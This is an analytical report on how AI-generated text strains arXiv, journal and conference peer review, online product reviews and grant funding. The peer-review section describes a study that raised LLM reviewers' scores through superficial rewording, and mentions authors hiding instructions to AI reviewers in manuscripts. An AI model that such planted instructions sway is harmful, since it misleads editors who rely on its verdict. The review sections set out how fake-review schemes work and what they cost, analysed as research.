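*Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers* (Lin, Shan and colleagues, 2025) examines 10,063 computer science papers posted on arXiv from 2020 to 2024 with words such as "survey" or "overview" in the title. The number posted each year rose throughout the period, and faster from around 2022–2023. The papers' average score on an AI detector also rose after 2022, as did the number of authors who posted more than three surveys in a month with fewer than two collaborators. More than five surveys of one new technical standard, the Model Context Protocol, appeared in about a month.

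None of these signs is conclusive. Computer science was growing, and detectors make mistakes. Lin and colleagues also compared ten surveys on one machine-learning topic and found that pairs shared an average of 60–70% of their references. This could mean that authors had used the same models to choose references, but surveys of a narrow topic also tend to cite the same important papers. It is harder to find an innocent explanation for authors who posted several surveys in a month, often on different topics and sometimes with no earlier work in the field.

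Even an accurate survey adds little if five others already cover the same ground. Readers have to work out which one to trust, and Lin and colleagues worry that generated surveys will cite one another and crowd out better work.

In October 2025, arXiv stopped accepting computer science surveys and position papers (papers that argue for a view) unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review (*Attention Authors*, 2025). The rule shifts work from moderators to peer reviewers, whose time is also scarce.

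arXiv added two more restrictions in 2026. Since January, new authors have needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author, whereas before an academic email address was enough. Since May, anyone who submits unchecked AI output has risked a one-year ban. CERN Courier (2026) reports that the ban requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as invented references or a leftover instruction from the model to fill in the real numbers. Experts in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) doubted that arXiv could enforce the ban at scale. It also mostly affects careless authors, since anyone who proofreads the text can remove such evidence.

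### What journal editors see

The management journal *Organization Science* has published unusually detailed figures on its submissions. Its *More Versus Better, Part III* reports that submissions have risen 42% since ChatGPT's launch. In the underlying study, *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) ran the manuscripts through Pangram, a commercial AI detector. The number with little or no AI text fell after the launch, so manuscripts with more AI text account for all the net growth. By February 2026, most submissions used AI in their writing to some degree.

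The heavily AI-written manuscripts were also harder to read. Gartenberg and colleagues used standard formulas such as Flesch Reading Ease, which gives lower scores to text with longer words and sentences. Scores were steady from 2013 until ChatGPT's launch, then fell sharply. A hard-to-read paper can still contain good research, so the editors' decisions are better evidence of quality. Editors overwhelmingly reject AI-written manuscripts without sending them to reviewers, and they rarely invite the authors to resubmit. However, an editor who dislikes the style of AI prose may also judge the research more harshly.

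Anna Wexler, who edits a bioethics journal, told Marketplace (*Academic journals are flooded with AI submissions*, 2026) that AI gives articles a "sheen" that makes them sound better while the underlying argument "isn't quite there". Her journal still seems able to filter out such papers, but an editor has to read each manuscript to do it. Preprint moderators have less time than editors to look for a missing argument. Paul Ginsparg, a co-founder of arXiv, says in a passage quoted in *Flooded Zones Part 1* that reading the abstract or skimming the full text often isn't enough to recognise worthless AI papers. He calls this an "existential threat" to the system.

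### Reviewers who use AI

The largest machine-learning conferences are under the most strain. The 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received nearly 29,000 submissions, about twice as many as the year before. Hiemstra (2026) gives an unofficial figure of 60,000 for the 2027 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). The previous ICLR had about 19,000 papers and nearly four reviews per paper. At that rate, 60,000 papers would need well over 200,000 reviews.

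Conferences can recruit more reviewers. AAAI tripled its programme committee to 28,000 people while submissions doubled, so the average number of papers per member fell by about a third. But a committee that triples in a year has to take on many people with little reviewing experience. Some conferences also require authors who submit papers to review, which brings in people who may not want to do it.

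Many reviewers use a language model for some or all of the work. *Flooded Zones Part 1* reports that Pangram's developers ran their own detector on the ICLR 2026 reviews and classed 21% as fully AI-generated. More than half showed some AI involvement. AI text was less common in the papers, only 9% of which were more than half AI-written. Pangram has a commercial interest in finding AI text, but detection errors alone seem unlikely to explain the result. The detector would have to misclassify about one human review in five, yet it classed only several hundred of 19,000 papers as fully AI-generated. *Organization Science* found some AI involvement in over 30% of its reviews.

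Banning reviewers from using language models has had limited success. The 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), with over 24,000 papers and 17,000 reviewers, included a randomised experiment in which some reviewers had to avoid language models entirely and others could use them for limited help. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports the results of an anonymous survey of 1,486 people afterwards. Of those under the ban, 22.5% said they had used a language model anyway, and 36.5% of those allowed limited help reported at least one forbidden use. Fewer than a tenth of reviewers answered, and people who broke the rules may have been less willing to admit it.

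The reviewer's policy made almost no difference to paper scores or final decisions, and the permissive policy made reviews only 5.5–7% longer. This is mildly reassuring, but the experiment compared policies, not actual AI use. If many reviewers ignored the ban and many others never used the AI help they were allowed, the two groups may have behaved similarly. The result therefore doesn't show that the verdicts in AI-written reviews match those in human-written ones.

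ICML also punished offenders by rejecting about 500 submissions whose authors had broken the ban as reviewers, according to *AI's latest casualty*. The penalty is strong because the reviewer is easy to identify and has a paper to lose. Many offenders probably escaped it, though. If half of the 17,000 reviewers were under the ban and the survey was representative, about 1,900 of them used a model, nearly four times as many as the conference caught. Some may have used a model only to understand the paper, which leaves no trace in the review.

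AI reviews may also be good. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI reviews with those of well-paid human experts, chosen because editors and authors had judged them unusually good. The AI reviews were better on every measure King and Worthington could construct. Earlier comparisons had been mixed. Human reviewers raised more detailed points than ChatGPT on 119 articles at *BMJ Open*. But two editors at a cardiology journal, who didn't know which reviews were AI-generated, rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria for 40 manuscripts. AAAI added a clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of the 22,977 papers it sent for full review in 2026.

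### Writing for an AI reviewer

A reviewer that is accurate on ordinary papers can still be easy to game once authors know how it will respond. If the reviewer is a language model, an author can get a score in minutes, revise the paper and try again before submitting, rather than wait weeks or months for one set of comments from a human. Authors can then improve their chances of acceptance by trial and error, much as websites do with search rankings.

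Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, tested how far superficial changes of wording could raise an AI reviewer's score when the research stayed the same. They used 100 papers:

- 40 that people had written and ICLR 2025 had rejected
- 40 AI-generated papers that Agents4Science 2025, a conference that accepts such work, had rejected
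- 20 that the journal *Nature Communications* had published

The main results cover the 80 rejected papers, whose authors would have the strongest motive to cheat. An AI reviewer rated each paper on a ten-point scale, eight times before the changes and eight times after. Li and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if the average rating rose and the increase was statistically significant (p < 0.05).

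The strongest version succeeded for about 38% of papers, and for more than half of those that the AI reviewer had originally scored as rejections. Among the successes, ratings rose by an average of 1.31 points with Google's Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer and 0.88 points with OpenAI's GPT 5.4 Mini. One paper's rating rose from 3, a rejection, to 6, a borderline acceptance, and its soundness and contribution scores also rose, although the research had not changed. Preparing a ten-page conference paper took about five minutes and cost about $1.

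These averages leave out the failures. If the other 62% of papers gained nothing, the average gain over all papers would be about 0.5 points with Gemini and 0.33 with GPT. The 38% also counts the best of three versions of each paper. Three independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false success about 14% of the time, so luck could explain some of the successes but probably not most. Both reviewers were small, cheap models, and a stronger one might be harder to fool. But the changes also worked to some extent on other models and with other reviewing instructions, so an author wouldn't need to know exactly which system a conference uses.

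At $50 an hour, five minutes of an author's time costs about $4, which brings the total to about $5. As in the earlier break-even example, a tiny rise in the chance of success would cover that. Penalties would be hard to apply because the result looks like ordinary editing. Some authors have instead hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their manuscripts, which editors can more easily detect and forbid.

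The danger depends on how much weight the AI review carries. At AAAI, the AI review was labelled and appeared alongside several human ones. Li and colleagues warn that inflated AI reviews could still sway the people who make the final decision. A human reviewer who pastes in a model's verdict without saying so is probably a greater risk, because the editor will count that verdict as an independent human opinion.

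Revising a paper in response to a model's feedback can also improve the paper. Google's Paper Assistant Tool gives authors private feedback before they submit, and several conferences have offered it. *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* (Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of authors who used it at ICML. Of the respondents with theoretical results, 35.4% said the tool had found significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix. Of those with experimental results, 31% said it had prompted them to run new experiments. Satisfied authors may have been more likely to respond, and Google helped run the programme. Still, repairing a proof raises the paper's quality as well as its score, so it isn't gaming. Whether a model's feedback improves papers or only their scores depends largely on whether authors can raise the score without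 making the repairs.

### Who gets help with writing

Much of the AI text in papers probably has nothing to do with gaming metrics. Most international journals publish in English, and researchers who work in other languages have long had to spend extra time or money on their writing. A language model does much of this work almost for free.

*AI-Assisted Writing is Growing Fastest among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) covers more than two million biomedical papers from 2021 to 2024. It estimates the share of AI-generated sentences in large groups of papers rather than in individual papers.

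| Authors' countries | Estimated AI share, 2021–2022 | Estimated AI share after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Non-English-speaking | 3.8% | 19.3% |
| English-speaking | 5.7% | 17.1% |

The estimates for 2021–2022 are probably mostly false alarms, since almost all of those papers predate ChatGPT. The share later rose by 15.5 percentage points in non-English-speaking countries and 11.4 in English-speaking ones. Adjusting for other differences narrowed the gap between these increases to about two points. Some individual countries differed more. The average share rose by 3.5 points in the Netherlands, which ranks first for English proficiency, and by 10.2 in China, which ranks 91st.

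The increase was also generally larger among authors who had fewer papers and citations, were earlier in their careers, or worked at lower-ranked institutions. Scientists whose use of AI rose most published slightly more than before, but the link was modest, and average output fell a little over the period. This looks more like people getting help with papers they would have written anyway than mass production.

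The evidence covers only published papers, so it misses whatever journals rejected, and it ends two years before arXiv introduced its cap. First authors who had recently published a lot also showed larger increases in AI text, particularly in non-English-speaking countries. That could reflect heavy demand for language help or the bulk production seen in the formulaic health papers.

Rules against AI text would therefore penalize some of the people who benefit most from it. *Flooded Zones Part 1* proposes that journals automatically reject any paper above a set AI-detector score and let authors check their score in advance. A researcher who wrote a sound paper in Chinese and had a model translate it might fail, while a paper mill could keep rewording its papers until they passed. arXiv's endorsement rule has a similar drawback, because a newcomer outside the main research networks may not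 know anyone who can vouch for them. A cap on submissions is fairer in this respect, since it limits how many papers people submit regardless of how they write them.

### Correct papers in bulk

Reviewers can reject a bad paper by finding what is wrong with it. They have a harder time deciding what to do with a paper that contains no errors but that nobody needed or whose authors did not do the work.

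Mathematics may face this problem first. The open letter *A new type of paper mill* (Dolores-Cuenca, 2026) describes a business that doesn't yet exist but could. It would train one AI system to recognise questions that mathematicians consider important and generate many of them. Other systems would try to answer the questions, and another would turn the successful proofs into a form that a computer can check, to filter out mistakes. The business would then sell authorship of the finished papers.

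A paper mill that used AI to produce mathematics papers would not need a high success rate. If each attempt cost $5 and one in a hundred succeeded, a correct paper would cost $500 to produce, half the lowest price that paper mills charge now. Dolores-Cuenca lists seven existing systems for mathematical problems and mentions the recent solution of the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, though it isn't clear how much human guidance that took. Some experts Dolores-Cuenca asked thought such a mill was plausible within a few years, and they could not suggest how journals would detect it. No journal checks that an author understands the paper or didn't buy it, and a buyer could defeat an AI detector by rewriting the text.

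Such papers would add to mathematical knowledge, unlike papers that report invented experiments. But they would make the publication record a less reliable measure of a person's ability. A university that hired someone for ten bought theorems might get a mathematician who can't prove another. Honest candidates would lose jobs and grants to people who had bought their results.

For now, wrong proofs are also a serious burden. The Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, which a reader quotes in a comment on *Flooded Zones Part 1*, warns of plausible arguments that are hard to tell from correct ones. Computer-checkable proofs would help with that, but cannot show whether a theorem is interesting or who proved it.

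A cap on submissions somewhat discourages correct but trivial papers, because each one uses up a place that a better paper could have had. It would do little against Dolores-Cuenca's mill, which could sell a hundred papers to a hundred customers, each with their own allowance.

Some proposals are more radical. Hiemstra suggests that conferences invite their speakers. The editor-in-chief of *Organization Science* says in WashU's *Analysis reveals AI’s impact on research, journals* (2026) that journals should design a new way of evaluating research from scratch instead of adjusting peer review. One reader of Dolores-Cuenca's letter suggests judging early-career researchers by discussing their work with them in depth, which would be hard for a buyer to fake. This would take evaluators longer than counting papers, and Dolores-Cuenca cautions that a poor talk can come from nerves or a language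 barrier.

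## Product review scores and generated reviews

Online shoppers can't handle a product before they buy it, so they rely on people who say they have used it. Shops turn those opinions into a star rating, usually an average between one and five, which serves as a proxy for how good the product is. A high rating persuades shoppers directly, and it probably also helps the product rank higher in the shop's search results, where more people see it. Research cited in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (Meng, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) suggests that readers find detailed reviews more credible and give negative reviews more weight than positive ones.

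### How sellers bought reviews on Facebook

The best account of the trade in fake reviews, *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021), predates ChatGPT. Research assistants for the study joined private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruited reviewers, and between October 2019 and June 2020 they identified about 1,500 products whose sellers were buying reviews. On an average day in 2020, about 23 groups were active, with around 16,000 members each, though some people belonged to several. Facebook sometimes deleted groups, but they soon reappeared.

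A typical deal worked as follows:

1. The seller posts a picture of the product and offers a full refund for a five-star review.
2. The reviewer finds the product on Amazon by searching for keywords from the seller. A direct link could alert Amazon.
3. The reviewer buys it at full price, so Amazon labels the review a "Verified Purchase".
4. About ten days later the reviewer posts five stars, preferably with a long text and photos.
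5. The seller refunds the price through PayPal. For about 15% of products the seller also paid a cash commission, which averaged $6.24.

Sellers wanted only reviewers who lived in the United States and had already posted other reviews. Fake reviews from bots and from foreign workers with limited English were cheaper, but Amazon's filters were more likely to catch them.

### What the fake reviews did for sales

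After sellers began recruiting paid reviewers, the weekly average of new ratings rose from 4.3 stars to a peak of 4.5, and the number of new reviews per week nearly doubled. Average weekly sales rose from about 16 units to 20, according to *Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews*, an overview by He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio. Some of the extra sales were the paid reviewers' own purchases, and many sellers cut prices or advertised more at the same time.

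To isolate the effect of the reviews, He and colleagues used a purge in mid-March 2020, when Amazon deleted far more reviews than usual. Sellers who had recruited reviewers just before or during the purge got little or no benefit from the reviews. Compared with their products, those of other review buyers improved in sales rank by about 16%. Both groups had paid people to buy their products, so the comparison should largely cancel out the effect of those purchases. Sales rank is a position in a list, so a 16% better rank does not mean 16% more sales. In a later model, described by UCLA Anderson Review, the average gain in unit sales is 27.2%, and honest sellers lose sales and profits.

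The evidence mostly contradicts some economists' argument that fake reviews could work like advertising, by helping good new products get noticed. Only 94 of the 1,500 products began recruiting fake reviewers in their first month on Amazon. In the eight weeks after recruitment stopped, the average new rating fell from 4.4 to 4.1, the share of one-star reviews rose and sales dropped. Many buyers had apparently expected something better. Amazon eventually deleted about half of these products' reviews, but only after more than 100 days on average, when the sellers had already benefited.

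### The price of half a star

Suppose a product has 100 reviews that average 3.8, which makes 380 stars in total. Adding n five-star fakes raises the average to 4.3 when

(380 + 5n) / (100 + n) = 4.3.

This gives n = 50/0.7 = 71.4, so the seller needs 72 fakes. In general, moving N reviews from an average of A to a target of T takes

n = N(T − A) / (5 − T).

A product with 1,000 reviews would need 715 fake reviews for the same improvement. If the shop rounds ratings to one decimal place, 60 fakes are enough for the first product, because an average of 4.25 appears as 4.3.

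He and colleagues also calculated what a fake review costs the seller. The seller refunds the reviewer but recovers most of that money, because Amazon passes on the price the reviewer paid, minus its fee. The seller still loses the product itself, plus the fees and tax. For a product that sells for $25 and costs $15 to make, each fake review therefore costs the seller $15 plus the fees and tax.

| Part of the cost | Amount |
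|---|---|
| Making the product | $15.00 |
| Amazon's fee (8%) | $2.00 |
| Sales tax (6.56%) | $1.64 |
| PayPal's fee (2.9%) | $0.73 |
| Total without a commission | $19.37 |
| Average cash commission, where the seller pays one | $6.24 |
| Total with a commission | $25.61 |

Without commissions, the 72 fake reviews cost about $1,394. The seller earns $8 from each genuine sale after Amazon's fee, so about 175 extra sales, or 2.4 per fake review, would cover the cost. If Amazon later deletes half of the fake reviews, the average rating drops back to 4.1.

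This budget doesn't list the text separately because the reviewer writes it in return for the free product. At OpenAI's March 2023 price of $0.002 per 1,000 tokens, with a token averaging about three quarters of a word, a language model could generate a 33-word review for about a hundredth of a cent. Even if generating the text saved the seller the whole commission, the cost of a fake review would fall only from $25.61 to $19.37, or by about a quarter.

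Language models also make it easy to write hundreds of reviews that don't repeat each other, in fluent English or any other major language. This removes the main weakness of the cheap fakes that Amazon's filters used to catch. But a seller still needs accounts with a believable history, a purchase for each review and a way to pay the reviewers. These costs largely set the price of an effective fake in shops that give weight to verified purchases, though a fake may cost little more than its account where anyone can post.

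The difference matters even more for attacks on rivals. Raising the first product from 3.8 to 4.3 takes 72 five-star reviews, but lowering a rival with 100 reviews from 4.3 to 3.8 takes only 18 one-star reviews. On Amazon, a verified one-star review of a $25 rival costs the attacker about $27, because the rival keeps the money. All the rival's competitors also share the benefit, so He and colleagues expected few such attacks on Amazon. On an open review site, the attacker doesn't have to buy anything.

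### Signs of AI-written attacks on Trustpilot

Trustpilot, a site for reviewing businesses, publishes both verified and unverified reviews. Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026), in *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, looked for effects of generative AI on these reviews without trying to detect AI text. They listed ten dates in 2023 and 2024 when OpenAI cut prices or released new models, and compared reviews from the seven days before each date with those from the seven days after. Verified reviews are harder to fake, so they used them as the comparison group and estimated the effect as the change in unverified reviews minus the change in verified ones.

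Relative to verified reviews, the average unverified rating fell by 0.017 stars after these dates. The share of one-star reviews rose by 0.34 percentage points, and the share of five-star reviews fell by 0.46 points. New models accounted for the change rather than price cuts, which makes sense if the text already cost almost nothing. Lerman and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that firms used AI to attack competitors, but Trustpilot's filters may also be better at removing self-praise than attacks, which would leave more of the attacks visible.

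The evidence is indirect. The study found no significant change in the number of reviews, their length or how similar they were to each other, although the researchers had expected AI text to be more uniform. The sample covers 2.8 million reviews but only ten dates, so one or two unusual weeks could strongly affect the results. One of the "after" periods is the week before Christmas 2024, when late deliveries could have made real customers angry, and unhappy customers are more likely to leave unverified reviews. The method also cannot show what share of reviews AI writes, because it misses steady use of AI between the dates and any fakes that Trustpilot had already removed.

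### How many reviews AI writes

Several platforms publish counts of the reviews they remove. Tripadvisor (2025) separately counts those it identified as AI-generated. TechInformed's *Trustpilot tackles review bombing with AI* and SalesTechStar's *Trustpilot Trust Report* give Trustpilot's figures for 2024, and Samantaray's *New ways we're protecting businesses on Maps* (2026) gives Google's for 2025.

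| Platform and year | What it removed or blocked | Number | Share of reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tripadvisor, 2024 | AI-generated reviews | 214,000 | 0.7% |
| Tripadvisor, 2024 | Fraudulent reviews | 2.7 million | 8.7% |
| Trustpilot, 2024 | Fake reviews | 4.5 million | 7.4% |
| Google Maps, 2025 | Reviews that broke any policy | 292 million | up to 23% |

These counts cover only the fakes that platforms caught, and each company has an interest in looking vigilant. Increases in the counts also don't show that fakes are becoming more common. DirectorsTalk Interviews' *Trustpilot Group delivers strong FY25 growth* reports that Trustpilot removed 7.8 million fake reviews in 2025, 73% more than the year before, but the company had also introduced new detection software. Tripadvisor detected more than twice as many fakes in 2024 as in 2022. In NBC DFW's *Here's how many fake reviews Tripadvisor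 found on its website in 2024*, Becky Foley, Tripadvisor's head of trust and safety, attributes this mainly to better detection, along with a stricter policy on rewarded reviews.

*Three percent of front-page Amazon reviews are now AI-generated* (Spero, 2025) gives an outside estimate from Pangram, whose AI detector several studies of academic papers have used. Pangram ran the detector on 30,000 reviews of 500 best-selling products and flagged 909, or 3%. Of the flagged reviews, 74% gave five stars, compared with 59% of the human ones. Pangram sells the detector, but a University of Chicago audit that included Amazon and restaurant reviews, *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025), also measured error rates close to zero for it, while open-source alternatives misclassified up to 78% of human text. Pangram's error rates generally stayed below 1% on short texts,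 according to The Decoder's *Pangram achieves near perfect results in AI text detection tests, study reveals*. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of human reviews, the true AI share on Amazon would be about 2%.

However, the share of reviews that are AI-written doesn't measure the share that are fake. Foley told CNBC that most AI-written reviews come from ordinary travellers who want to polish their writing. ABC News' *The internet is rife with fake reviews. Will AI make it worse?* reports that some people who aren't native English speakers use AI for the same reason. On Amazon, 93% of the reviews that Pangram flagged were verified purchases. These could come from honest customers who had help with their writing, or from the refund trade, in which every fake is a verified purchase.

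AI detectors also miss fakes that people write. A British government study from 2023, which Meng and colleagues cite, estimated that at least one in ten product reviews on third-party shopping platforms was probably fake. If that rate also held for Amazon's best-sellers in 2025, AI could have written at most about a third of the fakes there, even if every AI-written review was fake. This comparison is rough because the two studies cover different sites and years.

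### Whether readers and software can tell

Meng and colleagues tested whether people could recognise generated reviews. They took 25 real Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products and had OpenAI's o1 model write 25 more. They prompted it to use a casual tone and uneven sentences, and to make an average of five mistakes per ten reviews. The 288 British participants read all 50 reviews and judged whether a person or an AI had written each one.

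Participants were right 50.8% of the time, about the same as guessing. They judged 66% of the real reviews to be real, and 64% of the generated ones. They were more suspicious of praise, so they spotted generated reviews with high ratings more often than those with low ratings. This would give attackers another advantage when posting fake complaints.

Seven language models did no better, with accuracies between 36% and 50%. On average they recognised only 9% of the generated reviews. Meng and colleagues conclude that neither people nor machines can tell the difference, but they tested only general-purpose chatbots with no training for the task. The experiment also used only 50 reviews and one model to write the fakes, so its exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. The Chicago audit shows that a specialised detector can do far better than these chatbots. It is less clear how well detectors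 handle deliberately disguised text, and two of Pangram's competitors, GPTZero and OriginalityAI, were vulnerable to "humanizer" tools that disguise it.

### How platforms respond

Platforms increasingly look at how people post reviews instead of what they write. Foley says Tripadvisor's software searches for patterns such as sudden spikes in submissions and attempts to hide an internet address. Its investigators also pose as brokers of fake reviews. When a paid reviewer posts a review for them, they use its data to find that person's other reviews. Businesses that cheat lose ranking for a year, and repeat offenders get a red warning badge.

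Google pauses new reviews of a business after a burst of spam. It has also improved its detection of extortion, in which scammers post fake one-star reviews and demand payment to remove them. Amazon's *The Coalition for Trusted Reviews brings industry leaders together* describes a group through which several large platforms share information about fraudsters.

These measures rely on costs that AI has not removed. A fraudster who loses an account has to build or buy another one, however cheap the text is. But the measures are probably weaker against the Facebook trade, in which real people use their own accounts to review products they have bought. Meng and colleagues argue that review systems are open to mechanised fraud unless they can reliably verify purchases. Verification makes mass production expensive, but the sellers in the Facebook groups were already paying that expense. Fake accounts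 could also become cheaper to run. Lerman and colleagues point out that AI systems can increasingly browse websites and act on them without help.

Platforms disagree about whether honest reviewers may use AI. Spokespeople for Amazon and Trustpilot said the companies would allow AI-assisted reviews, according to an article on ABC News. Tripadvisor removes any review it identifies as AI-written, even if the stay was real, because it wants to avoid a "sea of sameness". Its rule is simpler to state, but it penalises honest travellers who need help with their writing.

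### The law and the Rytr case

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection law. Its *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) took effect on 21 October 2024. Among other practices, the rule bans buying or selling fake reviews and paying for reviews on the condition that they are positive or negative. The second ban covers the Facebook deals. The FTC can seek civil penalties from anyone who knowingly breaks the rule, according to Manatt's *FTC Issues Final Rule Banning Fake Reviews and Testimonials*. The FTC had also proposed banning sellers from reusing one product's reviews for a substantially different product, but left that out of the final rule.

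The US rule does not ban AI-generated reviews as such, although Spero describes them as illegal. The wording quoted by ZwillGen, a law firm, concerns reviews that misrepresent whether the reviewer exists, has used the product or had the experience described. A customer who asks a chatbot to tidy up an honest review misrepresents none of these things.

The FTC also brought a case against Rytr, a company whose AI writing assistant had a function for generating reviews and testimonials. The FTC alleged that the function could produce unlimited, detailed reviews from very little input and that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands, according to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation*. Rytr settled, and in December 2024 the FTC banned it from offering any such service for 20 years. Two commissioners dissented. One, Andrew Ferguson, argued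 that the tool had lawful uses and that nobody had alleged Rytr knew of any deception, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*.

Ferguson later became the FTC's chairman, and in December 2025 the agency cancelled the order after a review prompted by President Trump's AI Action Plan. The FTC concluded that the facts in its original complaint did not show a violation and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. The rule on fake reviews stayed in force, and the FTC sent companies a letter about complying with it. Fox Rothschild's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement With AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* (2026) interprets the letter as a shift from pursuing tools to pursuing the people who publish fake reviews.

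Cancelling the order probably made little difference to the supply of fake reviews, since it banned only one company's tool and any general-purpose chatbot can write them at almost no cost.

European law puts more responsibility on the businesses that display reviews. Since May 2022, EU rules have banned fake reviews and required traders to explain whether and how they check that reviews come from real customers. In the United Kingdom, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has banned fake reviews since April 2025. It also requires businesses that publish reviews to take reasonable steps to keep fakes out, so they bear some of the cost of checking.

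National regulators may struggle to reach the sellers. He and colleagues found US trademark records for the sellers of about 70% of the products in their sample, and 84% of those products came from sellers in mainland China. Amazon can remove such a seller's products without going to court.

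## Grant applications

A research funder has to pay for work before it is done. A panel of scientists reads a written proposal, usually with the applicant's CV and publications, and judges whether the project is worth doing and whether the applicant could carry it out. The proposal is an imperfect proxy for the project's promise, because writing a persuasive plan and running a laboratory are different skills. But a good proposal used to take weeks to write, which discouraged people with weak ideas from applying.

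Winning a grant then becomes a way to judge the researcher. Researchers use grants from the European Research Council (ERC), which funds basic research, to bargain for a more secure post or extra money from their university, according to Times Higher Education's *If the ERC is the victim of its own success*. Many universities also track how many applications their staff submit and what share succeed. A department can increase its number of applications by submitting weak proposals, and can raise its success rate by discouraging risky ones.

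Language models can now do much of the writing in a grant application. In Future Campus' *Research Grant System Teeters on the Cusp of an AI Hellscape*, an Australian researcher describes giving an OpenAI writing tool the criteria for a national grant, a guide to good applications, and the title and aim of a failed proposal. The researcher then needed only about twenty more prompts to make minor improvements to the first draft. The researcher thought the result could win funding with some polishing, though no panel has judged it.

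### More applications for the same money

Suppose a funder receives 1,000 applications and can afford 150 grants, a success rate of 15%. If applications rise by 50% to 1,500 and the budget stays the same, the success rate falls to 10%. With three reviewers per application, the number of reviews rises from 3,000 to 4,500, or from 20 to 30 per grant awarded.

The lower rate also gives people a reason to apply more often. An applicant with average chances used to need about seven applications per grant and now needs ten. But if everyone applies more often, the success rate falls again and the average applicant wins no more than before. The time it took to write a proposal used to slow this cycle.

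### The NIH limit of six applications

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the world's largest public funder of biomedical research. In July 2025 it announced that it would limit how many applications each principal investigator, the scientist who leads a project, could submit. Its main stated reason was that large numbers of rapid submissions from one person could unfairly strain its review system (NIH, 2025). It cited evidence that AI tools had enabled investigators to submit more than 40 distinct applications in a single round.

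Since 25 September 2025, NIH has accepted at most six applications per investigator per calendar year, including renewals and resubmissions. Training and conference grants are exempt. NIH also refuses applications if AI has "substantially developed" the whole or any section, because it doesn't consider them the applicant's original ideas. It allows AI help with limited aspects of an application, but its notice doesn't define "substantially". If NIH detects AI after awarding a grant, it can end the grant and refer the case for a misconduct investigation.

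Someone might send 40 applications to raise their chance of winning at least one grant. If each application has a 2% chance of success and the decisions are independent, that chance is 55% with 40 applications and 11% with six.

However, only 1.3% of applicants submitted more than six applications in 2024, according to NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025). If those applicants averaged ten each and everyone else averaged 1.5, the limit would remove only about 3% of all applications.

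### What has happened at NIH since

The number of applications has kept growing. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) reports a record 33,640 applications reviewed for the May 2026 round. By September 2026, before the deadlines for small-business grants, NIH had more than 35,000 under review for the January 2027 round. That round is the first to count toward the 2027 limit, so some researchers who had used up their six applications for 2026 may have waited for it. Nobody knows how many applications NIH would have received without the limit.

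Reviewers were also dealing with a backlog. The US government shutdown in October and November 2025 cancelled more than 370 meetings to review over 24,000 applications (Reed, 2025, *Emergency Modifications to NIH Peer Review*). NIH responded by having panels discuss fewer applications, and has kept this change because of the record volume. Most panels now discuss 30–35% of applications instead of about half. NIH can still fund applications in the middle third, but it relies on the written reviews without a panel discussion.

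### The European surge and its causes

The rise has been much steeper at the ERC. Its Starting Grants give early-career researchers about €1.5 million over five years. The call that closed in October 2026 drew 7,710 applications, 60% more than the year before, according to The Brussels Times' *EU research grant applications surge 60% amid €594m funding limit* (2026). Over the same period, the budget fell from €705 million to €594 million, according to Daily Baltic's *ERC starter grant success rate set to fall below 5%* (2026).

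The table compares this with NIH's main category of grants, using figures from NIH's *Fiscal Year 2025 By the Numbers* (2026). The last two rows show what the success rate would have been if only one of the two numbers had changed.

| | NIH research project grants, 2024 to 2025 | ERC Starting Grants, 2026 call to 2027 call |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 55,418 → 62,592 | 4,807 → 7,710 |
| Grants | 10,265 → 8,161 | 421 → 373 (planned) |
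| Success rate | 18.5% → 13.0% | 8.8% → 4.8% |
| New rate if only applications had changed | 16.4% | 5.5% |
| New rate if only grants had changed | 14.7% | 7.8% |

At NIH, the drop in awards hurt applicants more than the rise in applications did. NIH attributes the drop partly to paying for more grants up front. A four-year grant paid this way takes all four years' money from one year's budget, leaving less for other applicants. The number of awards fell again in fiscal year 2026, according to AAMC's *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026).

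A rise in applications explains most of the fall at the ERC, but AI may not be the main cause of that rise. The ERC had just widened eligibility from researchers two to seven years past their PhD to anyone up to ten years past it. Research POP's *ERC Starting Grant Applications Rise by 60%* (2026) notes that this makes it hard to attribute the surge to any one cause. The window doubled from five years to ten, so if researchers at every stage were equally likely to apply, applications would have doubled even without AI.

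The wider window cannot explain the earlier growth. Applications rose by 13% and then 22% in the two previous calls, according to ERC's *Starting Grants 2026 applications* (2025). Applications for Advanced Grants, which go to established researchers and were not part of the change, rose 37% between 2024 and 2026.

Some of that growth came from abroad. Briefly's *US grant applicants surge at prestigious European research agency* reports that the number of US-based applicants for Advanced Grants rose nearly fivefold in one round, which observers attribute to US funding cuts and perceived attacks on academic freedom. The effect on the total depends on their original share of applicants; if it was 2%, a fivefold increase would add 8% to the total.

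Funders also had surges in applications before language models. The ERC's first call, in 2007, drew 9,167 proposals for an expected 200 to 250 grants, according to The Scientist's *ERC flooded by first round of grants*.

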